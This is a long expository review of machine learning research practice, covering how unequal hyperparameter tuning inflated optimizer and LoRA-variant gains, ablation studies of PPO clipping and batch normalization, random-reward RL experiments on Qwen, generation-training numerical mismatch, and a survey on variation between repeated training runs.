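For each optimizer, the team varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no single change helped. In one search for AdamW, doubling the warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. This procedure can miss improvements that require changing two settings together, but it tuned every optimizer the same way. It required too much compute for the 1.2-billion-parameter models,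 so the team set those models' hyperparameters using a rule fitted to the smaller ones.

A loss improvement of 0.035 can equal a large saving in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. By that rough conversion, the improvement from two ordinary adjustments to AdamW was equivalent to about 20% of the compute.

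No optimizer had a speedup of more than about 1.4 over the tuned AdamW. The best ones reached 1.4 on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, models trained with the faster optimizers also did no better on benchmarks. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks, and those trained with Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 66.98%.

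Wen and colleagues trace much of the exaggeration to AdamW's learning rate. Several of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have shown the advertised speedup without being any better than well-tuned AdamW.

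Using identical settings for every method is unfair because different methods work best with different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Setting the learning rate to twice its best value erased the lead of one optimizer, Soap, over another, Mars. Stopping early can also mislead, because the loss curves of different optimizers may cross several times as the learning rate declines toward the end of training.

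### How much of the speedup survives

Later work supports the view that a speedup of 2 was mostly an artifact of weak baselines, but it casts doubt on the decline to 1.1. Muon and Soap transform a layer's whole gradient matrix at each step, whereas AdamW scales each weight's step separately. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and weight decay changed with model size according to the right rule. With the wrong rule, the speedup quickly vanished as models grew. So when an optimizer's advantage shrinks in larger models, the cause may be that its settings were poorly adjusted for their size.

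The follow-up *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found that Muon with ordinary weight decay gave a speedup of only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that directly controls the size of the weights was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its advantage grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the modified version's loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this result is less convincing because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, the same practice that had made earlier comparisons unreliable.

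Even groups that set out to tune fairly can disagree. In a similar benchmark from 2025, Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov's group used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in its most thorough experiments, which suit a few graphics processors, while Wen's group used at least 400,000, which suit a larger cluster. Wen's group also searched more learning rates for its larger models and settled on higher values. Both groups had good reasons for their choices, so equal tuning did not produce a single ranking.

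### LoRA and its many successors

Developers often fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B. The model then uses W + BA. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants. PiSSA, for example, starts A and B from the strongest components of W, whereas ordinary LoRA starts with A random and B at zero. Some claimed improvements are very large. The paper on one variant, DoRA, reported gains of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning, and the paper on another, LoFT, reported a further 40% over DoRA.

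In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate. Only one tuned both the learning rate and the batch size and compared methods at different ranks (the rank sets how large A and B are). The team then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants over a wide range of learning rates. These are some of the accuracies (in percent, averaged over three runs) for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on math problems.

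| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A paper that tested both methods at a learning rate of 0.0002 would report that PiSSA is 3 points better, and one that tested both at 0.0011 would report that it is 4 points worse. At their best learning rates, the methods are 0.2 points apart, well within the variation between runs. The team's other comparisons were similar. On a small Qwen model, the best scores for LoRA and all nine variants were within 0.84 points of one another. On models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores for LoRA and the four variants tested were within 2 points.

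Lee and colleagues also offer a partial explanation, based on the curvature of the loss at the start of fine-tuning. In the one-weight model of training, a run diverges at a learning rate of 2/a, where a measures how steeply the loss curves. PiSSA's curvature was roughly 10 times LoRA's, and its best learning rate on the Qwen model was 10 times lower. For two other variants, the curvature was up to 100 times as high, but the best learning rate was only about 18 times lower. So curvature predicts the direction of the difference in learning rate well, but its size only roughly. The explanation fits less well on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, where PiSSA still worked at a learning rate of 0.0011, at which the other methods collapsed on at least one of two tasks. Based on starting curvature alone, PiSSA should have failed first.

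He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve school math problems. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and ordinary LoRA 52.82%. At 0.0001, the best learning rate for ordinary LoRA, it scored 75.51% and the best variant scored 75.59%, a difference of one problem on a test of 1,319.

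He and colleagues explain LoRA-GA's early lead by the size of its first gradients, which are about 100 times larger than LoRA's. At a very low learning rate, ordinary LoRA's weights barely change. Raising the learning rate fixes this and removes most of the reason to prefer LoRA-GA. The experiments used one fixed random seed, so they can't show which of the closely matched methods is best, but the choice of seed is unlikely to explain why an 11-point lead shrinks to almost nothing.

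Neither paper shows that every variant is useless. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers reported an advantage of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates. They also note that some variants may better preserve the original model's knowledge, a benefit that accuracy on the new task doesn't measure.

### Conclusions about language

In the cases so far, the researchers wanted to know which method scores highest. Some linguists instead train language models to study what a type of network can learn about grammar or how well it imitates human reading. Poor tuning can mislead them too, because a network that fails to learn a grammatical rule may be incapable of learning it or may have had the wrong learning rate.

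*On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (Ning, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three earlier studies of this kind while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the conclusions about what the models had learned, and even reversed the ranking of models.

Tuning each network for the lowest loss wouldn't completely solve this problem. The settings that give the best next-word predictions may not be the ones that best bring out a grammatical ability, and a claim about what a type of network tends to learn should hold for more than one choice of settings. Ning and colleagues recommend reporting how results vary across settings. If a conclusion holds for nearly all reasonable settings, readers can more confidently attribute it to the network design.

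### What counts as equal

Giving each method the same number of trials is an improvement, but a trial doesn't help every method equally. Suppose method B's developers know from experience which settings work well and narrow the search range, so that three settings in ten now score 90. B's expected best score becomes 90 − 20 × 0.7ⁿ, and it overtakes method A on the second trial instead of the seventh. The method and the official budget are unchanged, but the developers did some of the tuning before the count began. Dodge and colleagues say there may be no way to account for this past experience, which often favors the older and better-known method. It can also favor a new method whose developers have worked with it for a year.

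Trials also take longer for some methods than for others. In the comparison of logistic regression with a neural network, one trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network, which is 25 times as long. Methods with more hyperparameters also need more trials to search equally well. Allowing them extra trials hides the additional computation users would need, but holding them to the same number may understate what they can do.

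*When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) shows how much a comparison depends on the choice of budget. It compares Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. With equal training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, Muon led on images and AdamW led on language, partly because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. A more efficient implementation could change that result, since Wen and colleagues cite work that got the overhead of such optimizers below 10%. When each optimizer was given only one randomly chosen setting, Muon fell short of the best result by 13.66% on average, compared with 7.52% for AdamW. Muon resembles method B in the example, since it can reach better results but does worse without tuning.

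Researchers therefore have to decide what they want to know. To find out what a method can achieve, they should tune every method until further trials stop helping. To advise users who can run only ten trials, they should compare tuning curves at ten trials, using search ranges that those users could have chosen. In both cases, they should check that the best value of each hyperparameter lies well inside the range they searched, because a best value at the edge suggests that a better one lies outside. They should also retrain the winning settings with new seeds, because the best score from many trials is usually partly due to luck. Melis and colleagues found that their tuner's best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of such repeats.

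A team that can't run a full search should tune the learning rate first. In the Gemma experiments, PiSSA reached at most 16.1% when only the batch size was tuned, at a learning rate of 0.00002. Tuning only the learning rate gave about 20.6% at each of three batch sizes.

### Knowledge, effort or incentives

Like a missing seed analysis, unequal tuning can come from a lack of money or incentive as well as from a lack of understanding.

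The researchers very likely knew that tuning matters. Melis and colleagues warned about it in 2017 and Dodge and colleagues in 2019, and a broad comparison of optimizers in 2021 again found that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. Nearly all of the 64 LoRA papers came later. But a researcher can know that learning rates matter without knowing that a particular baseline would be twice as fast with a different one. Those who copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe probably didn't know this, or they would have expected someone to expose their weak baseline. If so, they were badly wrong about how the baseline would perform with a different learning rate. But because they copied the learning rate from the same source, their papers are closer to one mistake that spread than to several independent ones.

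Limited compute is sometimes a good excuse for not tuning every method equally. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of training runs, and nobody can run a full hyperparameter search on a very large language model. The excuse is weaker for fine-tuning small models, where trying eight learning rates for the baseline would have revealed most of the problem.

The clearest failure of knowledge involved the developers of an optimizer called Sophia, who did tune AdamW's learning rate for their comparison. According to Wen and colleagues, their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. When Wen and colleagues used fully shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below 0.5 billion parameters. The developers had found the right learning rate for their own code but didn't know that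 it depended on the shuffling, which more trials on the same code would not have revealed.

Incentives probably also matter. Soap's developers were among the few who tuned the baseline separately. They claimed a speedup of 1.4, while most developers of competing optimizers claimed 2. Soap's figure was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, but it was also the least impressive.

The errors nearly always favor the new method, but this doesn't prove that anyone tuned unfairly on purpose. Developers adjust a new method constantly while they build it, and usually run the baseline only when they need something to compare it with. Selection would produce the same pattern even if the errors were random, because when a poorly tuned new method loses to a well-tuned baseline, its developers usually drop it or keep working on it instead of publishing.

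## Testing whether a method works for the stated reason

A method can outperform others in a fair comparison without working for the reason its developers give. Comparing equally tuned methods shows which one scores higher, but papers usually also explain why, for example by claiming that the method keeps updates small or gives each layer steadier inputs. Researchers test such explanations with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one component of a training recipe and measure the effect.

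An ablation can contradict an explanation of why a method works, because the explanation implies what would happen if the method were changed. Suppose developers claim that a component improves the score by reducing some disturbance inside the network. If they are right, removing the component should lower the score and increase the disturbance, and reintroducing the disturbance while keeping the component should eliminate the improvement. Showing only that the score drops is weaker evidence, because it would also drop if the component worked in a different way.

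Ablations can mislead too. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, so each looks useless. If the developers tuned the other settings for the complete recipe, removing a component may hurt only because those settings no longer fit. A component may also help in one version of a recipe and hurt in another. The thorough remedy is to test and retune every combination, but four components that can be on or off have 16 combinations, and nine have 512.

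### How TRPO and PPO limit an update

The reinforcement learning algorithms TRPO and PPO are a good example, because researchers have tested the stated reason for PPO's success in detail. Both algorithms improve a policy using actions that the previous version of it took. The *advantage* A of an action is an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Both algorithms also use the ratio

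ρ = (action's probability under the new policy) / (its probability under the old policy)

Making good actions more likely and bad ones less likely raises the average of ρ × A. But this average is a reliable guide only near the old policy, since the data came from there, so the new policy has to stay close. TRPO sets an explicit limit δ on the KL divergence between the two policies:

maximize the average of ρ × A, subject to KL(new policy, old policy) ≤ δ

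In theory the limit applies in every situation, but in practice TRPO limits the average over the situations the agent met. Enforcing the limit requires expensive calculations, so PPO's developers put the restriction into the objective itself:

maximize the average of min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action has an advantage of 1. Raising the action's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 raises its term in the objective from 1 to 1.2, but raising the probability further leaves the term at 1.2.

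Many researchers believed that PPO outperformed TRPO because of clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, showed that clipping can't keep updates small by itself. PPO takes many gradient steps on the same data. At the first step, the new policy is identical to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping doesn't change the step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and how steep the objective is. If the step moves the ratio in the example from 1 to 1.5, nothing pulls it back to 1.2, because the objective is flat at 1.5. Steps that improve other actions can even push the ratio further, because all actions depend on the same weights.

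The team confirmed this on Humanoid, a simulated human body that must learn to walk. The largest ratios in PPO runs consistently exceeded the clipping limit. The average KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs, but it behaved differently in two versions of PPO with the same limit, so something other than the limit must have affected it. This helps explain why a larger network led to much larger PPO updates on Hopper despite the clipping.

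### Nine details in the code

The standard PPO code contains nine implementation details that the PPO paper leaves out or barely mentions:

- It limits how far the value network's predictions can move from its previous ones (value clipping).
- It divides rewards by a running estimate of the spread of their discounted sum.
- It draws the initial weights by a special method (orthogonal initialization) and scales them differently in each layer.
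- On some tasks, it lowers the learning rate during training.
- It caps the rewards.
- It rescales the agent's observations to have mean 0 and variance 1.
- It caps the observations.
- It uses the tanh function between layers.
- It caps the overall size of the gradient.

Engstrom and colleagues could test all 16 combinations of only the first four. They trained agents on Humanoid and on Walker2d, a two-dimensional, two-legged walker, with five seeds per combination and the best learning rate for each. PPO needed the reward scaling, the special initial weights and the falling learning rate to reach the highest scores.

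They then compared PPO and TRPO with and without the details. These are the average rewards, each estimated from at least 80 agents:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the usual PPO code scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO, and implementation details account for 79% to 90% of that lead, depending on the order in which the changes are made. Switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO adds 99 points, and the details then add the other 371. In the opposite order, the details add 423 points to TRPO, and switching to PPO adds 47. Someone who compared only the usual PPO code with plain TRPO might credit the lead to clipping.

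The lead on Humanoid can't be divided this way, because PPO is 88 points better than TRPO without the details but 224 points worse with them. Engstrom and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the choice of algorithm does not seem to matter significantly once the details are fixed. With the details, the 95% intervals on Humanoid are far apart, at 785–827 for PPO and 979–1083 for TRPO. Their main conclusion still holds, because the details had a larger average effect than the algorithm on every task, about 1.8 times as large on Humanoid and 5.4 times as large on Hopper.

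### Removing the clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also trained a version of PPO that used such details but no clipping. It scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. All three scores were higher than those of the plain version, which had clipping but none of the details. They concluded that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well.

However, they did not tune the versions equally. For plain PPO, they searched over the clipping limit, the value network's learning rate and the learning rate schedule. For the version without clipping, they also searched over which details to include and how to set them, because no standard configuration existed. The full PPO used the standard configuration, so the version without clipping had a tuning advantage over both. It still scored 425 points lower than the full PPO on Walker2d, well outside the margin of error.

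The same concern applies to TRPO's score of 1030 on Humanoid. The team also searched over the details for TRPO and let its KL limit change during training. An equally wide search might have improved PPO's score of 806.

The settings found by the search also suggest that clipping has an effect. Without clipping, the policy's learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower than in full PPO. A lower learning rate also keeps steps small, so it may have partly replaced clipping. If so, the experiment shows that clipping is replaceable, which doesn't mean that it has no effect.

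### Fifty choices and 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tested far more details. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. When every choice was set at random, the agents almost always learned nothing. They therefore divided the choices into eight groups, varied one group at a time together with the learning rate, and kept the rest at values known to work. They compared the options for each choice by the 95th percentile of each option's scores, which is roughly what a team could expect from the best of 20 random trials.

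When six objectives were tested with the same implementation details, PPO's was the best on four robots and among the best on the fifth. V-trace, another of the six, closely resembles PPO without clipping and did worse than PPO on all five robots, which suggests that clipping matters. But the values known to work came from PPO's standard code, which may have given PPO an advantage. The comparison didn't include TRPO, so it doesn't contradict the finding that PPO owed most of its lead over TRPO to implementation details.

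Some of the details mattered a great deal. Performance on Humanoid improved by 66% when the weights in the policy's last layer started much smaller, so that the first actions barely depended on what the agent observed. Andrychowicz and colleagues call the importance of the initial policy their most surprising finding, since papers rarely mention it. Value clipping, one of the nine details in PPO's code, lowered performance at every limit they tried. The developers presumably added it because they expected it to help.

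Other effects depended on the task. Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The team writes that it is not sure why the scale matters so much.

### Batch normalization and the charge of alchemy

A method can be reliable for years while its users believe a wrong explanation. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced *batch normalization* in 2015. For each unit in a layer, it takes the unit's values x across the current batch of examples and computes

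normalized x = (x − batch average) / batch standard deviation

The network then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), which describes a talk by Ioffe, batch normalization cut training time from 30 days to 15, and the higher learning rates it allowed reduced that to three days.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement from batch normalization to a reduction in *internal covariate shift*. When training updates the early layers of a network, the inputs to the later layers change, so the later layers have to keep adapting. Batch normalization was supposed to help by holding the average and spread of those inputs steady.

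The explanation was too vague to test easily. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt point out in ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* that the original paper never specifies how to measure the shift, and that other researchers nevertheless soon repeated the explanation as fact. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) similarly argues that a vaguely defined cause is hard to prove wrong.

In a December 2017 talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Google's Ali Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017) and used batch normalization as an example. He said it "works amazingly well. But we know almost nothing about it," according to UBC MLRG's lecture slides *Batch Normalization* (2021). Facebook's Yann LeCun called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He agreed that understanding is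 good, but argued that inventing new methods is also an important goal, and that in the history of technology working devices have almost always come before the theory of them.

The two positions are more compatible than their tone suggests. Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who worked on the talk together, wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they meant "alchemy" as a name for a way of getting practical results, not as an insult. If LeCun is right about history, engineers are justified in using a method before anyone understands it, but that gives them no reason to believe a particular explanation of it. Rahimi's later proposals were also fairly modest. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports that he and several colleagues recommended deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time and checking whether the rest still works.

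### Putting the disturbance back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by reducing shifts in layers' inputs. Deleting batch normalization makes training worse, but this doesn't show why it helps. So the team kept it and brought back the shifts by adding random noise after each normalization, with an average and spread that changed at every training step.

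An image classifier with noisy batch normalization trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one with no normalization, even though its layers received less steady inputs than the unnormalized network's did. If steady inputs were the reason batch normalization helped, the noise should have removed the improvement. The noise was strong enough to matter, because the same amount stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

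Averages and spreads may be the wrong measure of the shift, so the team also tried another. They computed the gradient for a layer, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. A large difference between the two gradients means that the layer's task has changed. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had about as much internal covariate shift as networks without it, and often more.

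Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move. A smoother loss permits larger steps, as in the one-weight model of training. They measured this smoothing in real networks and proved that it occurs under certain conditions. They also tried other normalization methods, which made the inputs shift more than in an ordinary network but still smoothed the loss and improved training about as much as batch normalization did.

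The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The team tested the old explanation by adding input shift while keeping batch normalization, but it did not test the new one by making the loss rough again to see whether the improvement disappeared. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation, attributing the speedup to training the length and direction of the weights separately. Both effects could contribute.

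Batch normalization remained important after the old explanation failed. It won a Test of Time award at ICML in 2025, where, according to Conference Intel's *Batch Normalization* (2025), Ioffe presented a revised account of how it works.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each math problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each answer whose final result is correct and 0 to the rest. The obvious explanation for any improvement is that the model learns from the rewards which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by replacing the correct rewards with worse ones. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before this training.

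| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

So rewards that carried no information about which answers were right produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But this result depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the uninformative rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all of the models, the uninformative rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

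Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (One table in the paper lists 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the observed gain.

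The team also changed the habit directly by making Qwen begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. This raised Qwen's score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by more than 21 points. When the team rewarded only boxed answers that contained no Python, the gain disappeared. When it rewarded wrong answers that contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 remained. So code explains much of the effect of rewarding boxed answers, but not of rewarding wrong ones.

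### Why random rewards do anything at all

It is harder to explain how a coin toss can push a model in any consistent direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, uses PPO's clipped objective and computes the advantage of each answer by comparing it with the other answers to the same problem:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If most of the answers that receive random rewards are correct, then most of the penalized answers are correct too, and the effects of the rewards and penalties cancel out on average. The share of correct answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

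Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping caused the gain from random rewards. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before it hits the limit, but from 0.01 it can rise only to 0.012. Clipping might therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though results varied a lot between seeds and some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of the paper, but named clipping as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026.

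Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, had already repeated the experiment with the same model, the same training problems and matching hyperparameters. They found that performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it, the opposite of the original result. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal.

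That calculation is less decisive than it looks, because it compares only the sizes of the two contributions. With random rewards, the larger one points in a random direction at each step, so it mostly cancels out. If the steps are roughly independent, a contribution 17 times smaller that always points the same way catches up after about 17², or 289, steps, and the main runs by Shao and colleagues lasted 300. The repeated experiment is therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is.

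Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. Their mathematical model can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. It measures how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy, and by its own formula they destroy all of it on average.

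Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the benchmark problems in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, summarizes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also introduced a generator of new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues reply that gains also occur in other models. Their Llama example is weak support, because they acknowledge that the models it came from show signs of having seen MATH-500.

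The starting scores are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise Qwen's score considerably before any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in this and similar papers with official or standardized results, because a starting score that is too low makes any training look more effective.

In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still treated the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, from the same month, uses the effect without settling its cause. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. When a math instruction accompanied the strings, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but the outcome was sharply different without the instruction.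 The researchers treat random-reward training as a way to find out what a model can almost do already.

### Two programs with the same weights

Reinforcement learning on language models often collapses, with rewards falling after hundreds of steps of progress. Work from 2025 and 2026 traced many of these collapses to software problems, which practitioners could mistake for problems with the learning rate, the reward or the algorithm.

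To save time, most teams use one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This *generation-training mismatch* undermines the ratio ρ in PPO and GRPO, because the policy that generated the answers differs slightly from the one in the training program. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny difference can change which parts these models use.

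In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed the mismatch to the number format. Most teams use BF16, which covers a huge range of sizes but is coarse. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in the older FP16, so FP16's rounding errors are eight times smaller. Switching to FP16 made the training and inference programs agree much more closely and made training more stable. To check whether FP16 simply produces better answers, the team tested a small DeepSeek model on math problems and found that it scored about the same in either format.

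Still, changing the number format affects more than the mismatch. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that many updates are also too small for BF16 to record. For instance, a weight of 1 stays at 1 if an update raises it by less than about 0.004.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a cleaner ablation. The researchers built VeXact, a generator that matches the training program to the last bit, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used generator. They first used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm without clipping, so that clipping could not hide the effect. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved until about step 280, then its validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.534.

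They got a similar result with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. VeXact also remained stable with two further seeds and with a Llama model, so the collapse was not one unlucky run.

The mismatch was easy to overlook because it was tiny for most tokens. For a few, however, the two programs' probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7, far above the 20% limit that clipping is usually meant to impose on changes. In one vLLM setup, the usual warning sign, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies, looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

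The team then used VeXact to test existing remedies. The best one gave less weight to tokens on which the two programs disagreed too much and discarded whole answers by the same test. Training with it closely tracked the run without mismatch. Discarding answers based on how far the policy had moved since generating them worked less well, as one would expect if the mismatch was the cause.

Researchers still disagree about how the mismatch develops. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the numerical part as roughly constant during training, whereas *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes and recommends adjusting the learning rate schedule. If such a schedule worked, that would not show which account is right, because smaller steps can prevent a collapse whatever its cause. Similarly, a lower learning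 rate may have made up for the missing clipping in PPO.

### What practitioners could predict afterwards

The mismatch research improved counterfactual knowledge the most. A team whose run collapses can now repeat it with matching probabilities and find out whether the mismatch caused the collapse. The explanation also predicted which remedies would work better. The evidence comes mainly from math problems, so it is uncertain how far the explanation applies to other tasks.

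The PPO research also helped, but mostly by showing whether a change helps or hurts, and by how much. Practitioners can look up roughly how the performance of five simulated robots changes if they alter the initial weights or stop rescaling observations. These results are less useful for a new robot, because nobody has explained why some details help on one task and hurt on another.

Practitioners already knew that batch normalization sped up training and allowed higher learning rates. Their explanation implied that noise would stop it from working and that any substitute would have to keep the inputs steady, but neither turned out to be true. They now know the correct results, and they have a plausible explanation for them that has been tested less thoroughly.

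Research on spurious rewards has achieved the least so far. Two teams ran nearly the same clipping experiment and reached opposite conclusions, so nobody can say with confidence what turning off clipping would do. The research did give researchers a useful control: training with random rewards and on several model families before crediting a new reward for an improvement. Shao and colleagues applied part of this check to two published methods that used little or no correct feedback. Both methods worked consistently on Qwen models but rarely on others, so crediting their rewards alone would have led to the wrong prediction for Llama.

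## Asking for predictions before the run

Most of the evidence so far about what practitioners expected is indirect, because it comes from explanations and claims they published after seeing the results. A more direct test of their counterfactual knowledge is to ask them to predict the result before the run.

Few researchers have asked people who train networks for such predictions. The largest survey covers the simplest question, what would happen if someone ran the same recipe again.

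### 901 answers about repeated runs

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, measured how much identical runs differ and asked practitioners how much they expected them to differ. They trained six image classifiers under 11 combinations of software versions, with 16 runs per combination. They did this once with varying seeds and once with every seed fixed, so that only hardware and software could cause differences. These are the largest gaps in accuracy that they found between the best and worst of 16 runs, in percentage points:

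| Classifier | Seeds vary | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The figure of 90.4 arose because 4 of the 16 LeNet5 runs learned almost nothing. The 2.9-point gap for WideResNet, the largest network, is between runs that reached 77.3% and 80.2% accuracy.

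In February 2020, the team emailed 19,333 people who had contributed code to public deep learning projects and received 901 valid answers. Of these respondents, 63.4% were unaware that runs with fixed seeds can differ, and another 20.4% were unsure. Only 10.4% expected such runs to differ by 2 points or more. Even for ordinary runs, 31.9% were unaware of any variation and 21.8% were unsure.

Respondents who expected no variation were wrong about all six classifiers. But the 10.4% is not the share of respondents who got the size of the variation right, because the gap between fixed-seed runs was below 2 points for four of the six. For ordinary runs, 80.7% of answers put the gap below 5 points, which was too low for the three small LeNet classifiers and correct for the three larger networks.

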